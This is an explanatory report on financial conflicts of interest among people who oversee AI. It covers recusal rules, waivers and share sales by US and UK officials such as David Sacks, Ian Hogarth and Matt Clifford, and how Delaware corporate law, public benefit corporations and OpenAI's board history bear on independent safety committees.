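If enough members have conflicts, nobody may be left to decide. Courts have traditionally made an exception for this, called the rule of necessity, which lets a judge with a conflict hear a case if otherwise no judge could. Justice Patrick Crooks of Wisconsin cited it when he declined to step aside from a disciplinary case against a fellow justice, David Prosser, according to IAALS's *Judicial Recusal*. Prosser and another justice had already withdrawn, and Prosser wanted the rest to do the same, which would have left no one on the court to rule on his conduct.

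Without the exception, recusals can determine who wins. In 2010 the federal appeals court in New Orleans was considering a suit by Mississippi property owners, who claimed that energy companies' emissions had worsened Hurricane Katrina. A three-judge panel had let the suit go ahead. Seven of the court's 16 judges withdrew, and the remaining nine voted to rehear the case, which canceled the panel's ruling. Then an eighth judge withdrew. The court no longer had a quorum, so it dismissed the appeal, and the companies won without a ruling from the full court on the merits. *Reining in Recusals* (Van Orsdol, 2023) warns that people can use recusal strategically and proposes ways to prevent this when a full appeals court rehears a case.

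The necessity exception is risky in AI oversight because a company or government could use it as an excuse. If a lab pays all its committee members in shares, it can truthfully say that no member is free of conflicts. Henry Paulson's waiver during the financial crisis rested on a similar argument, that the government could not do without him.

The better remedy is to have alternates, people without a stake who are chosen before anyone knows which decisions they will face. In Wisconsin's trial courts, another judge from the same county or a neighboring one can take over a new case with little trouble or delay. But an alternate on an AI committee would need security clearance or a confidentiality agreement, and would have to read the same papers as the members all year to know the lab's models well enough to be useful at short notice.

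Alternates make sense when conflicts are occasional. A judge with shares in a few companies can still hear most cases, and a CAISI official with shares in one lab might still test other labs' models if the results would not affect that lab. But on a committee that oversees only one company, a member who owns that company's shares would have to step aside from every release decision, and the alternate would be doing her job.

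## How have these rules worked for officials who oversee AI?

Governments want officials who understand AI, and many people who do have worked for AI companies or invested in them. Since 2023, the United States and Britain have usually handled these ties by negotiating a mix of asset sales and recusals with each official individually.

### David Sacks and his waivers

David Sacks, a venture capitalist (an investor who buys stakes in young companies), advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency from January 2025 to March 2026. He influenced the rules AI companies face. For instance, he helped draft the administration's AI Action Plan and promoted an executive order against state AI laws. He also kept his job at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he founded.

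He could hold both jobs because he was a special government employee, a status for temporary experts who serve no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (2025) reports that he agreed to join the administration only if he could stay at Craft.

The White House counsel, David Warrington, gave Sacks a waiver for crypto on March 5, 2025. The sentence that The Lever quotes waived any conflict over "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry." That wording let Sacks work on rules for all crypto companies, but not on a contract or lawsuit involving one company he had invested in.

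Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million of crypto assets, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2025). Sacks kept stakes in private crypto companies, which are hard to sell. These stakes made up less than 3.8 percent of his investments, and the White House concluded that they were too small to be likely to affect his service. It later made the same finding about Howard Lutnick.

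The White House did not publish the total value of Sacks's investments, so the percentage is hard to judge. If they were worth $1 billion, 3.8 percent would be $38 million, or 19 times what our overseer holds in lab shares. But a 10 percent fall in those stakes would cost him only 0.38 percent of his portfolio, while the overseer might lose a much larger part of hers. There seems to be no good evidence on whether the dollar amount or the share of wealth affects people's judgment more.

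The waiver covered work that could affect large sums. Sacks promoted the GENIUS Act, a 2025 law on stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a constant price of $1. Craft owned 7.8 percent of BitGo, which works with stablecoin issuers. At BitGo's 2023 valuation, that stake would have been worth more than $130 million. BitGo advertised that its service fit the new law and filed to sell shares to the public two months after the law passed. Sacks's spokeswoman said the law contained no specific benefit for BitGo, which may well be true, but a law can raise a company's value without singling it out.

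Sources disagree about when Sacks received his second waiver, which covered AI. The Times dates both waivers to March 2025, but *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* (Loizos, 2025) dates the second to June. The most likely explanation is that the White House signed it in March and published it later, since Axios (2025) reported that the memo went online on June 13.

The date of the AI waiver matters because in May Sacks negotiated a deal to send 500,000 American AI chips to the United Arab Emirates. The White House said he stayed out of matters affecting his finances until he had sold the conflicting assets or received a waiver. If he had the AI waiver by March, he may have been free to negotiate while he still owned shares in AI companies. If he received it in June, he should first have sold any shares that the deal would directly affect. His public filings omit the dates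 of his sales, so outsiders cannot check whether he did. His spokeswoman said that none of his holdings benefited from the deal.

According to the AI waiver, Sacks was selling his stakes in large AI companies, including Meta, Amazon and xAI. The Times counted 449 other investments with ties to AI that he had kept, directly or through Craft. The White House had labeled 11 of them as AI interests and the other 438 as software or hardware, although 41 of the companies had "AI" in their names. The White House reasoned that many of the software companies did not yet use AI "in any material way" in their core business, but conceded that many probably would. This reasoning is weak because AI policy made today can affect a company that adopts AI next year.

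The Times's count probably overstates the conflict, though, because it includes companies that merely promote AI features on their websites, as many software companies now do. A decision on chip exports would have little direct effect on most of them.

The White House also said that Sacks had sold, or begun to sell, "over 99 percent" of the holdings that might raise a concern. This could be true by value even though he kept stakes in more than 400 companies. An investor who sold ten holdings worth $198 million in total and kept 400 worth $2 million in total would have sold 99 percent. Most small stakes in start-ups end up worthless and a few grow a hundredfold, so their present value is a poor guide to what a favorable policy could earn their owner.

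Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, said David Sacks had received "sham ethics waivers" in Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). She compared them to an advance pardon because they assured him that the government would not prosecute him for work the criminal statute normally forbids. Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments at substantial personal cost, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers.

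His point about the cost is plausible, especially because special government employees cannot defer the tax on such sales. The ethics office's approval is less reassuring, because the White House wrote in the crypto waiver that it had consulted the office but made the decision itself, and Trump had fired the office's director a month earlier.

None of this proves that money changed Sacks's advice. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist and one of Sacks's fiercest critics, said Sacks's judgment bothered him more than his conflicts of interest. Someone with the same views and no shares might have given the president the same advice. Selling the remaining stakes would not have changed Sacks's views, but it would have made it much harder to blame his advice on his investments.

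Selling shares would not have removed Sacks's financial interest in All-In, a podcast he co-hosts. The Times estimated that ticket sales for its annual conference rose from $15 million to roughly $21 million during his first year in government. His spokeswoman said he had given up AI and crypto revenue from the podcast, such as sponsorships, but could share in ticket sales.

The 130-day limit also raised doubts. In September 2025, Warren and seven other members of Congress wrote to Sacks to ask how many days he had worked (Senator Warren's office, 2025). If he had worked every weekday since the inauguration, he would have passed the limit on July 25. Craft said Sacks split his weeks between Washington and California to stay under it. That would be possible but tight, because the limit allows him only about half of the year's roughly 260 weekdays, and a day in California counts too if he does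 more than trivial government work on it.

Sacks' role ended after the 130-day limit, according to AI Directory. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) notes that he then became co-chair of the president's council of science advisers. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that he was stepping back from day-to-day involvement in AI policy.

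### Collin Burns's sale

Collin Burns reportedly sold his Anthropic shares to take a job directing CAISI and then lost the job within days. The Commerce Department had chosen Burns, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic, in April 2026. CAISI tests models from Anthropic and its rivals, so the sale removed the stake that would have mattered most.

By the department's account in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), it decided to appoint Chris Fall while Burns was going through onboarding. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. A spokesman praised Fall's scientific leadership, and an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve.

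The obvious alternative explanation is politics. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk. The department did not cite this dispute as its reason, and no public evidence settles the question. Burns's status is also a little unclear. Mitchell's article originally stated that he would leave CAISI, but a correction now states that he had not finished joining it.

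No public record seems to show how many shares Burns sold or at what price, so outsiders can't calculate what the sale cost him. Anthropic's shares began trading publicly about seven months later. If their value doubled in that time, he gave up a gain of $1 million for every $1 million of shares he sold. He may also have owed tax immediately if he sold before he could get a certificate to defer it.

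The government could avoid much of this by completing the appointment first. A new director could take office, stay out of work that affects her old employer, and then obtain a certificate of divestiture and sell her holdings within the usual 90 days. CAISI would have a partly recused director for up to three months, which is awkward but much better than asking people to give up a fortune for a job they may not get. If the department dropped Burns because he had worked at Anthropic, the sale could not have prevented it.

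### Paul Christiano's two roles

In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can halt a release. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on model testing at CAISI, the government office that evaluates OpenAI's models. The Foundation says he is still a senior adviser there, which would mean he holds both posts at once, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* describes the CAISI job in the past tense.

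The Foundation said in a one-sentence footnote to its announcement that, at CAISI, he will take no part in anything related to OpenAI or in any model evaluation. CAISI does not appear to have published recusal terms of its own, for him or for its staff in general, beyond the ordinary federal rules.

Those rules explain why the recusal is so broad. When an official serves as a director of an organization, the criminal statute treats that organization's financial interests as the official's own. The Foundation holds a large stake in OpenAI's business, so Christiano has a legal conflict even if he owns no shares. A damaging report on an Anthropic or Google model could help OpenAI, so he stays out of evaluations of every company's models.

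But testing models is central to CAISI's work, so the government loses most of what Christiano could do there. He can presumably still advise on research and standards. But a testing standard for all developers would also affect OpenAI, and it's unclear from the footnote whether that makes it an OpenAI-related matter. If it does, he has very little left to do at CAISI; otherwise, he could help write the tests that OpenAI's models have to pass while serving as a director of the OpenAI Foundation.

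Recusal also cannot erase what he learned in his earlier work at CAISI, which may include how the government tests models and how models from OpenAI's rivals performed. Confidentiality rules still apply to him, but it would be hard to tell whether that knowledge had influenced his advice to OpenAI.

OpenAI's committee gains an unusually qualified skeptic in Christiano. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three years. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. Someone who has said this in public would find it embarrassing to approve releases without pushing back. But his convictions don't replace financial independence, and the Foundation did not disclose in its announcement what it pays him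 or whether he still has equity from his earlier job.

The move probably adds more to oversight at OpenAI than it takes from the government, as long as the committee uses its power. An expert's knowledge is more useful on a body that can stop a release than in an office that mainly tests and advises. But the committee looks at only one lab, while CAISI looks at several. If CAISI's best people left for company boards one at a time, each move could seem sensible while the government gradually lost its ability to check the companies.

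It is harder to see why he should keep the CAISI post. The work left in it is of little use to the government, and his staying gives people reason to suspect that OpenAI has an ally in the office that tests it. Christiano separated himself more fully in 2024, when he gave up his seat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust to join the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called.

### Ian Hogarth's fixed sale price

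In June 2023, Britain chose the investor Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, its counterpart to CAISI. Hogarth owned stakes in several of the companies whose work the taskforce would examine. The UK's code of conduct for members of public boards requires appointees like him to declare their private interests. The department's most senior civil servant then agrees with each of them how to remedy any conflicts.

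*Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, records that he sold his shares in Anthropic and in two smaller companies, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his stake in Faculty, an AI consultancy, although the department had not considered it a conflict. He kept a shareholding in Stability AI, a maker of image generators, but arranged not to profit personally from it.

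Hogarth received the shares' price as of June 2023, when he became chair, regardless of when the sale took place. This meant he did not benefit from any later rise in their value before the sale, whereas an owner normally would.

Suppose our overseer agrees on her first day to sell her 20,000 shares at that day's price of $100, and the sale takes a year to complete. If the price rises to $150, she still gets $2 million and the buyer keeps the extra $1 million. If she votes for a delay and the price falls to $90, she also gets $2 million. She therefore has no stake in the lab's success from the first day, even though she still holds the shares. A blind trust cannot remove that stake if the trustee is unable to sell the shares.

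A sale price fixed in advance holds whether the value rises or falls only if a buyer commits at the start. A later buyer will not pay $100 for a holding that has fallen to $90. The department did not publish how Hogarth's contracts dealt with a fall in value.

Hogarth had a second set of conflicts because he remained a partner at Plural, a venture capital firm. He agreed to stay out of Plural's decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies within the institute's scope, and not to share confidential government information with outside interests. He would also take no part in government procurement involving companies in which he had a financial interest.

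The UK government announced in June 2023 that he had agreed to sell holdings in companies that built AI models or safety tools. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2024) added his fuller declaration to a public register in October 2024, 16 months after his appointment.

### Matt Clifford at ARIA and Anthropic

Matt Clifford, another technology investor, helped set up the AI taskforce and later joined the advisory board of the institute that grew out of it. In January 2025 he became the prime minister's adviser on AI. *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists 39 direct holdings besides a stake in Faculty. They include Helsing, which develops AI for the military, and the San Francisco Compute Company, which runs a market for computing power.

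The department made him sell only his stake in Faculty. It froze his other holdings in AI, computing and digital skills, so he could not make new investments in those fields or change the size of his stakes without permission. He also had to leave discussions of any matter in which he had a financial interest and stay out of all public procurement. For ten weeks after the appointment ended, he could not advise his venture capital firm, Entrepreneur First, on investments. A freeze like this prevents an adviser from trading on what he learns in government, but he still gains if his policies make the companies more valuable.

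The terms for selling Faculty also differed from Hogarth's. They capped what Clifford could receive at the price on the day he signed, rather than fixing it at that price. Under a cap, our overseer could not profit if the lab's shares rose before she sold them, but she would still lose $200,000 if a delay cut their price by 10 percent.

Clifford was also the founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk research. In 2026 he took a job at Anthropic, leading its work with governments outside North America, and planned to keep the ARIA post. McDonald (2026), the science minister, told Parliament that officials learned of the plan on July 31 and agreed terms in August, under which Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and the company would get no advantage from information he obtained at ARIA.

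The arrangement lasted less than a week after Anthropic's appointment of Clifford became public on September 2. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the appointment "a clear conflict of interest" in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister. Clifford decided on September 6 to resign as chair of ARIA and said he didn't want the new job to distract from its work. According to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, the Guardian reported that pressure from senior members of Parliament had forced him out. Nobody has alleged that he did anything improper.

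Onwurah pointed out that much of ARIA's research concerns AI or relies on it. A chair who recused himself from all of it would miss a large part of the agency's business, but taking part would mean helping to fund his employer's field. ARIA also has a commercial license with Anthropic. Anthropic said that Clifford had no part in those dealings and could not see them, because ARIA's executives handled them separately with outside lawyers. That is a sensible precaution, but the executives knew that their agency's chair was now an Anthropic employee.

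Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy raised a different concern, that someone who takes detailed knowledge of government AI policy to a company can weaken the state's position when it later argues for caution. Neither recusal at ARIA nor resignation would address this.

McDonald agreed that Clifford would stay until November 6 while the government looked for a successor, under stricter terms. ARIA had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was applying them. It could not enter partnerships with Anthropic during that time, and Clifford could not use his position to help the company's fundraising or public profile. The ban on partnerships is stronger than a recusal because it does not depend on how his colleagues behave in his absence, but it could also prevent ARIA from making a useful deal.

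Clifford had to step aside from other decisions about AI only if they might give Anthropic a "disproportionate benefit." He could therefore work on a research program that helped every AI company equally, even though one of those companies paid his salary. Mark Carney's screen in Canada has a similar gap. McDonald also did not say in his letter whether Clifford had received any Anthropic equity, which would have been worth knowing two months before the company's shares began trading.

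Onwurah had asked whether any conflict is too serious for recusal to manage. McDonald described how officials had assessed Clifford's case but named no threshold. In *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, asked the government to publish its assessment. The government does not appear to have done so, though McDonald said his officials would look at ways to strengthen the process. A reasonable threshold would be whether the conflict involves the public body's main work. By that test, the chair of a museum could work for Anthropic and recuse themselves from decisions about buying software, but the chair of an agency that funds AI research could not hold both roles.

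Disclosure was uneven as well. The science department had published Clifford's shareholdings, but ARIA (2026) collected details of its board members' personal shareholdings and left them out of its public register. That register, dated January 2026, still listed Clifford as vice-chair of the AI safety institute's advisory board. There seems to be no public account of whether he left that board before joining Anthropic.

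### What each arrangement removed

The table applies the three elements of a financial conflict to these officials. "Knowledge" means knowledge of their own stake.

| Official | Stake | Knowledge | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks | Large AI holdings sold, hundreds of smaller ones kept | Stays | Stays, under waivers |
| Burns | Anthropic shares reportedly sold | Nothing left to know about those shares | Lost with the post |
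| Christiano at CAISI | Stays, through his OpenAI post | Stays | Goes for OpenAI matters and all model evaluations |
| Hogarth | Goes for the main AI holdings, at June 2023 prices | Little left to know | Stays, apart from some procurement |
| Clifford as adviser | Faculty sold, the rest frozen | Stays | Goes for procurement and matters in which he had a financial interest |
| Clifford at ARIA | Stays, through his Anthropic job | Stays | Goes for decisions that favor Anthropic |

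None of these officials' published terms include a blind trust. That is understandable, because many of their shares were in private companies and would have been hard for a trustee to sell. A trust also cannot remove a conflict between two jobs, so Christiano and Clifford could have ended theirs only by leaving one of their posts, as Clifford eventually did.

Hogarth's arrangement dealt best with the shares themselves. He kept nearly all his power as chair, unlike Christiano at CAISI, and gave up the kind of gains that Sacks could still make on hundreds of companies. Such terms don't always drive experts away. Hogarth took the job even though the terms probably cost him a great deal of money, since Anthropic grew enormously between June 2023 and its stock market listing.

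## What does company law ask of directors who own shares?

A director of an AI lab can own $2 million of its shares and vote on releasing its models, and most investors would be glad that she owns them. A federal official with the same holding risks prosecution if she works on a test report about those models. Delaware company law governs the directors of Anthropic and of the business that the OpenAI Foundation controls, because both companies are incorporated there.

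### Why companies want directors to own shares

Shareholders own a company, but directors run it with the shareholders' money. A director who owns no shares loses little if she overpays for a merger, but one who owns 1 percent of the company loses $1 million for every $100 million it wastes. The Delaware judge Kathaleen McCormick (2024) applied the same reasoning to Musk's 21.9 percent stake in Tesla in *Richard J. Tornetta v. Elon Musk et al*. She wrote that the stake gave him "every incentive" to make the company grow, because he gained over $10 billion whenever its value rose by $50 billion.

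Fan and Nguyen (2025) explain in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that venture capital firms usually insist on a board seat when they buy shares, because it lets them watch over a risky investment. Delaware law does not require directors to own stock, but a company's charter or bylaws may. These documents may also set other qualifications, so a lab could require some of its directors to own none.

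The same shareholding becomes a conflict of interest when a director's job is to protect other people. Like the overseer with $2 million of shares, she would lose money if a release were delayed, while most of the harm from an unsafe release would fall on others.

Under Delaware law, owning shares does not create a conflict for directors of an ordinary company. They may consider outsiders only as far as this also benefits stockholders, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), however, must balance stockholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and the public benefit named in its charter. These can easily conflict in a release decision.

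### The duty of loyalty and section 144

Delaware directors owe the company and its stockholders a duty of loyalty, which means they must put those interests ahead of their own. A director breaches this duty if, for example, she gets the company to buy her house for twice its value. Courts normally defer to a board's business decisions. But when the people behind a deal have a serious conflict of interest, a court may apply a test called entire fairness, and the defendants may then have to prove that both the process and the price were fair.

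Section 144 of Delaware's corporation law, which the state rewrote in March 2025 through Senate Bill 21, offers ways to avoid that test. Under the current text, in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, if a majority of the disinterested directors approve a director's deal with the company, a court cannot block the deal or award damages against her because of her conflict. Those who approve it must know the material facts and act in good faith and without gross negligence. If most of the board has a conflict, the deal needs the approval or recommendation of a special committee of at least two members, all of whom the board has determined to be disinterested. The deal is also protected if disinterested stockholders approve it in an informed and uncoerced vote, or if the defendants show that it was fair.

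Similar rules protect deals with a controlling stockholder. A Clearway Energy stockholder challenged them, claiming that the company's majority owner had made it overpay for an asset connected to a wind project in Idaho. He argued that the new law unconstitutionally took away the power of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to do justice in such cases, and that it canceled existing claims. Bookout, Micheletti and Larkin report in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions Providing Safe Harbors* that the state's Supreme Court rejected both arguments on February 27, 2026. It held that the Court of Chancery can still hear these claims and that the legislature may change what a successful plaintiff can obtain.

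Section 144 has little to do with most decisions to release an AI model. It covers deals between a company and its own directors or officers, or with other organizations in which they have a stake, and selling a model to the public is usually neither. The statute also doesn't count a benefit that stockholders generally share as a "material interest". If a release raises the share price by 10 percent, our overseer gains $200,000, but she still counts as disinterested because the other stockholders also gain 10 percent. She would have a conflict if the lab planned to license the model to a company she owned.

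### Section 365(c) and public benefit corporations

The PBC statute has its own protection for directors. Under section 365(b), in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, a director who balances profit against public benefit satisfies her duties if her decision is informed and disinterested, and at least someone of sound judgment would approve it. A director with $2 million of stock might seem to fail this test, since she stands to gain from favoring profit.

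Section 365(c) rules that out by providing that a director's ownership of the PBC's stock "shall not alone" create a conflict of interest when she makes such a decision, unless it would also create one in an ordinary company. The exception could apply to a venture investor on the board whose preferred shares entitle her to be paid first if the company is sold, because she might favor a quick sale that leaves the other stockholders with nothing. It would not normally apply to a rise in the share price after a release, since that benefits every stockholder.

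Section 365(c) is sensible because founders and investors sit on many boards. Without it, they would lose the protection given to disinterested directors whenever they weighed profit against the public benefit. A stockholder could then sue them for delaying a profitable product, and the company could not answer that they were disinterested. The rule protects a shareholding director equally whether she votes for safety or for release, but it does not address the possibility that her shares affect her vote.

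Delaware law does not require a director of an AI lab that is a PBC to recuse herself from release decisions just because she owns shares. A lab that wants her to do so has to write its own rule, as OpenAI did in its early years when it reserved some votes for directors without a financial stake. Section 365(c) does not prevent this, because it defines a conflict only for the statute's own balancing test.

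Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen PBCs that trade on public markets or plan to, but notes that case law on their directors' duties is scarce. The first written decision on what PBC directors owe stockholders in a sale of control came in July 2026. It concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students and was running out of cash. Two existing lenders offered a rescue that could raise their ownership from about 25 percent to about 85 percent, at $2.25 a share, compared with the $15.50 investors had paid in 2021. The directors one lender had chosen recused themselves, and a special committee of three disinterested directors approved the deal.

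Other stockholders sued because they thought the committee had not looked hard enough for a better offer. The court dismissed the case, holding that the directors of a PBC do not have to seek the highest price. According to a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026), they "can and must" balance the other interests too. The plaintiffs had accepted that the committee was disinterested and never alleged that it had failed to inform itself about students or the public benefit.

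This helps a board that wants to delay a model at the stockholders' expense, but it equally helps a board that wants to release one. Cooley points out that MPower's directors won because nobody alleged that they had failed to balance, and they did not have to show that they had balanced well. The case also did not involve a dangerous product, and no court seems to have decided yet how section 365(c) applies to one.

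### Seven directors, five with shares

Suppose a lab is stricter than Delaware law and makes every director who owns its shares step aside from release decisions. If five of its seven directors own shares, only two are left to decide, and Delaware's voting rules don't allow those two to act as the board.

A board normally needs a majority of its seats present to hold a valid vote, so a board of seven needs four directors. The bylaws can lower this number, but not below a third of the seats, which here means three. If the five directors who own shares leave the room, the two who remain are too few for a quorum. If the five stay and abstain, there is a quorum, but a motion needs votes from a majority of those present, so the other two directors cannot pass it.

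If recusals leave the board unable to act, a lab that needs board approval for every release can't release anything. But if executives may release a model unless the board objects, the board can't block a release, and the lab has less oversight than it had before the recusals.

The full board can avoid the problem by creating a standing committee in advance, made up of the two directors without shares, and giving it the board's power over releases. The committee's quorum is a majority of its own members, so those two could make a valid decision while the other five continued to handle budgets and sales. Nobody would have to recuse themselves from release votes, because the five shareholders would not be on the committee.

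Two members are still too few. If one is ill, the committee normally has no quorum, and if the two disagree, it has no majority. Delaware law lets a board name alternates for a committee, but they must be directors, and all the other directors own shares. The lab would do better to replace one of the five with someone who owns none. A committee of three can decide by two votes to one, and it can still meet when one member is away.

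Another solution is to use the charter, which can give some directors more votes than others on particular matters. If each of the two directors without shares had three votes on releases, they would have six of the board's 11 votes and could form a quorum by themselves, though they would still have to agree with each other.

The committee's main weakness is that the five directors who own shares remain a majority of the board. If the committee exists only by a board resolution, they can vote to abolish it after it blocks a release. Writing its powers into the charter makes this harder because stockholders must also approve any change, though they may well do so if the committee is costing them money. The committee's members also depend on whoever can remove them. Stockholders with a majority of the votes can usually remove a director without giving a reason, though at Anthropic a trust whose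 members own no shares elects most of the board.

Fan and Nguyen want company law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI start-up. That would deal with this conflict only if committee members could not own shares.

### Independent on paper

A committee can satisfy the formal rules and still do what the chief executive wants. In 2018 Tesla's board gave its chief executive, Elon Musk, stock options worth up to $55.8 billion. Musk and his brother Kimbal, also a director, recused themselves from all the votes and most of the meetings. The company told its stockholders that key directors were independent.

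McCormick found otherwise after a trial. Antonio Gracias, a committee member who worked on the plan, had made a fortune by investing in Musk's companies and regularly vacationed with Musk's family. The committee's chair, Ira Ehrenpreis, testified that he and Musk "were not on different sides of things." Musk proposed the size of the award, and he set or changed the timetable before six of the ten meetings about it. His absence from the vote made little difference because he had already shaped what the directors voted on.

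Robyn Denholm, another committee member, was not a personal friend of Musk's, but she owed most of her wealth to her pay as a Tesla director. She later received $280 million from selling some of her Tesla options and called it "life-changing." Her other job paid about $3 million a year. McCormick wrote that outsized pay, unlike ordinary pay, can compromise a director. According to Goodwin (2024), McCormick considered one director, Linda Johnson Rice, clearly independent. Rice had let her Tesla options expire unused.

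Musk has since won his options back. Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues (2025), in *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk's 2018 Pay Package*, report that the justices had "varying views" on whether anyone had breached a duty. The justices agreed only that canceling the whole plan was the wrong remedy, and awarded $1 in damages. The court therefore neither overturned nor endorsed the findings about the directors.

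A similar lawsuit would also be harder to win today. McCormick treated Musk as a controlling stockholder even though he owned only 21.9 percent of Tesla. Under the 2025 law, someone without a majority of the votes or the right to choose most of the board must hold at least a third of the votes to count as a controlling stockholder. If a listed company's board decides that a director is independent under stock exchange rules, a plaintiff now needs "substantial and particularized facts" to show otherwise.

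An August 2026 case shows how strong this presumption is. The chief executive of Whole Earth Brands had allegedly leaked confidential information to his father, who was trying to buy the company. One director had received more than $12 million through an executive relationship with the company's executive chairman, who was a longtime associate of the father. The court still considered that director disinterested, according to Sidley's *Strayed from the Path* (2026).

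Whole Earth's board nevertheless lost the protection of section 144 at this early stage of the case because of how it handled the chief executive's recusal. He stepped aside when the bid arrived, refused to promise to stop sharing information, and later resigned as chief executive but remained a director. The board then sent him the special committee's papers and let him attend a meeting about the committee's work. A safety committee could make the same mistake by keeping a recused director on the mailing list for test results.

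### Do special committees change outcomes?

Most of the evidence on special committees comes from takeovers, where researchers can at least measure the price. *Form Over Substance?*, a study of managers' bids for their own companies between 2003 and 2009, found that bidders offered more when the target had a special committee. The committees may have bargained harder, but boards that form them may also be more careful in other ways, so the study does not show that the committees caused the higher offers.

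A 2013 change in Delaware law allows a before-and-after comparison. Restrepo (2018), in *Judicial Deference, Procedural Protections, and Deal Outcomes in Freezeout Transactions*, explains that courts had previously applied the entire fairness test whenever a controlling owner bought out the other shareholders. After the change, a buyer could avoid that test by using both a special committee and a vote of the minority shareholders. The share of deals with such a vote rose from under 40 percent to over 80 percent, but deal outcomes did not change significantly. Nearly all the deals had special committees both before and after 2013, so the comparison is evidence about the effect of adding a vote but provides little evidence about the committees themselves.

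Special litigation committees are a closer parallel to a safety committee, because their members have to judge their own colleagues. When a stockholder sues directors on the company's behalf, the board can ask a few uninvolved directors to decide whether the case should continue. *The Decisions of the Corporate Special Litigation Committees*, by Myers, found that these committees settled the claims or pursued them against at least one defendant about 40 percent of the time, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. Lawyers had long assumed that the committees always let their colleagues off.

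It's impossible to tell from that figure alone whether the committees were fair, since nobody knows how many of the claims deserved to go ahead. Another study, described in *An Empirical Study of Special Litigation Committees* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance), found consistent evidence of bias toward management. Committees were more likely to favor management in states where courts deferred more to the committees. The states may differ in other ways, but this suggests that outside review, which a safety committee usually lacks, makes a committee more independent.

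### Who can enforce a PBC's purpose?

The people whom an unsafe model might harm cannot sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit, because under section 365(b) directors owe them no duty based on that benefit. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that the PBC form gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate." The statute does mandate that directors balance the interests, but only stockholders can enforce this.

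The plaintiffs in an unlisted PBC must also together own at least 2 percent of its shares. In a listed one, they need 2 percent or $2 million worth, whichever is less. If an unlisted lab is worth $500 billion, 2 percent is $10 billion, which few people other than its largest investors could own. Once the lab is listed, $2 million is enough. Our overseer's holding would just qualify, and a campaign group with a rich donor could qualify too.

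The group would find it harder to win the case than to get into court. It would have to show that the directors were uninformed or had a conflict, or that no sensible person would have approved the release. Under Section 365(c), it could not prove a conflict just by showing that the directors own shares. Directors without a conflict also do not breach their duty of loyalty by failing to balance the interests, unless the charter provides otherwise. This matters because Delaware companies can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

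The company must also give stockholders a report on its public benefit at least every two years. The report must include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, and facts about how well the company has met those objectives. The statute does not require the company to publish the report or have an outsider check it, but a lab could add both requirements to its charter or bylaws.

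## How independent is OpenAI's safety committee?

OpenAI once held its directors to a stricter rule than Delaware law does. In March 2019 the nonprofit that ran OpenAI created a for-profit arm to raise money and announced that only a minority of its directors could hold a financial stake in the business at one time. When investors' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission, only directors without a stake could vote. On a board of nine, at least five directors could always vote, so recusals would not leave the board unable to act.

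### The firing and return of Sam Altman

The rule covered stakes in OpenAI, but some directors had other kinds of conflicts. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist, left the board in March 2023 because he was investing in companies that used OpenAI's technology. Shivon Zilis, an executive at one of Elon Musk's companies, left the same month, while Musk was setting up a rival AI lab. A third director left to run for president. Nobody had replaced them by November. The board had shrunk from nine members to six, so four votes were enough to fire the chief executive.

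On November 17, 2023, four OpenAI directors removed Sam Altman as CEO. Three were outsiders without OpenAI equity, and the fourth was the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. They said publicly only that Altman had not been consistently candid with the board. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to the whole staff, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to accept. Altman was back within five days. Of the four directors who fired him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

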